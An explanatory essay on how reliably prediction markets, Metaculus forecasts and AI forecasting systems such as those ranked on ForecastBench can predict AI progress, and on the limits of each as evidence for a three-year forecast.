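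Good calibration data for these AI markets are hard to find, and a simple accuracy figure can mislead. If a market lists ten companies, someone who answers "no" for every one will be right nine times out of ten without naming a winner. A fair test would take the prices at a fixed point, such as a month before the deadline, and compute a Brier score over many months. Even then, the contracts for one month are not independent, because only one company can win. Two years of monthly markets would provide 24 results, and the same company would be the winner in many of them.

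Thin trading limits these markets too. If other traders are offering only $2,000 worth of contracts at prices between 30 and 40 cents, anyone with $2,000 can raise the apparent probability by 10 points, perhaps out of enthusiasm for a favourite company. A well-informed researcher could correct the price, but she might earn only a few hundred dollars for two days of careful work.

Traders have even less reason to correct a wrong price when the deadline is distant. A three-year contract on an event with a 5 per cent chance might trade at 15 cents. Betting against it costs 85 cents and returns $1 with a probability of 95 per cent. The expected profit is about 12 per cent over three years, less than a government bond paying 5 per cent a year would return. A sensible trader would not make the bet unless the exchange paid interest on the money, as some do, so the price could stay at three times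 the true probability.

The Treasury market is worth about $32 trillion, so it has none of these problems, but its prices reflect many things besides AI, from wars to pensions. Prediction markets cover much more relevant questions, but people trade much less money on them. Nobody is likely to run an active market on whether one laboratory's new training method will produce a chemistry system within three years.

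### Why Metaculus's date moved later

Metaculus members state probabilities for points and reputation, so the site doesn't need traders. In August 2025, their median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028, so the expected wait had grown from 20 months to 25. AI models improved rapidly at mathematics and programming over roughly the same period.

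The question's terms probably explain much of the gap. They require one system to do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, once used for its silver medal
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
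- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Current models would find the puzzles and the mathematics easy. But a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams, the Loebner contest no longer runs, and customers aren't asking for a chatbot that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. A laboratory could have a system capable of all four tasks and never demonstrate it. As months pass without anyone trying, forecasters can reasonably move their dates later even if they think AI is improving faster than they expected.

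Andrews and Farboodi found something similar with Metaculus's harder question on "general" AI, which also requires robotic skills and had a median date of October 2032 in July 2026. The forecast date moved later after 13 of their 30 releases. But on other questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, even those 13 releases seem to have made forecasters more optimistic on average.

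Some forecasters may also have concluded that robots or long tasks are harder than they thought, and the people answering in 2026 were not all the same as in 2025. The median alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. A civil servant who copied the date without reading the terms might easily have told her minister that AI was slowing down.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

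AI systems can forecast almost anything on request, including questions too obscure for a market. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. It generates "dataset questions" from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market questions" from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

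"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were as good as superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 15 per cent of the time. That doesn't rule out equality, but it is little evidence for it. Cassi's figure is 41 per cent, which is more convincing evidence of equality.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison all come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The AI systems answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. It acknowledges that this estimate gets less reliable over time,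 and has promised a new round with human forecasters in autumn 2026.

Copying is the more worrying objection for someone who wants to borrow a forecast. In one of the institute's earlier tests, GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had access to. A system that copies a good market will be accurate, but the civil servant could have read the price herself. She could learn little from its record about how well it would do on her own question, which has no price to copy. She also shouldn't count a market and an AI system that had access to its prices as separate evidence.

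Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, its main example, superforecasters put the probability at 100 per cent, the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90. This is weak evidence, because moving from 90 to 100 per cent on a single event that happened improves a Brier score by only 0.01. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer, although its point about the old baseline is correct.

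Results from Metaculus are mixed. In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. But Good Judgment quotes Metaculus as saying that its Pros, a selected group of human forecasters, have beaten AI models "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition between them. Anyone can enter the Cup, so winning it is different from beating the Pros, and the winner of any large contest has usually been lucky as well as skilled. These results suggest that the best AI systems are now better than most people at short-term questions and perhaps about as good as a superforecaster working alone.

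### Three years ahead

The civil servant's question differs from these tests in subject and length. ForecastBench reports results by question type but not separately for AI progress, and most of its dataset questions concern things like conflicts, prices and Wikipedia pages. A system can do well on many of these questions by predicting little change, but that approach would have failed on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

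New systems appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard after only 50 days, and Good Judgment describes the Metaculus competitions as short-term. A system built in 2026 can't have a record of three-year forecasts until 2029, and its developers will probably have replaced it by then.

Researchers couldn't fairly test a current model on the past instead, by asking it in 2026 to forecast AI progress from the end of 2023, because its training data covers what happened next. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't remove it. The *Financial Times* dealt with this by checking when each model's training data ended, which is feasible when forecasting a decision a few weeks ahead. A fair three-year test would need a model whose training data ended in 2023, and a model that old would forecast much less well than the one the civil servant wants to consult.
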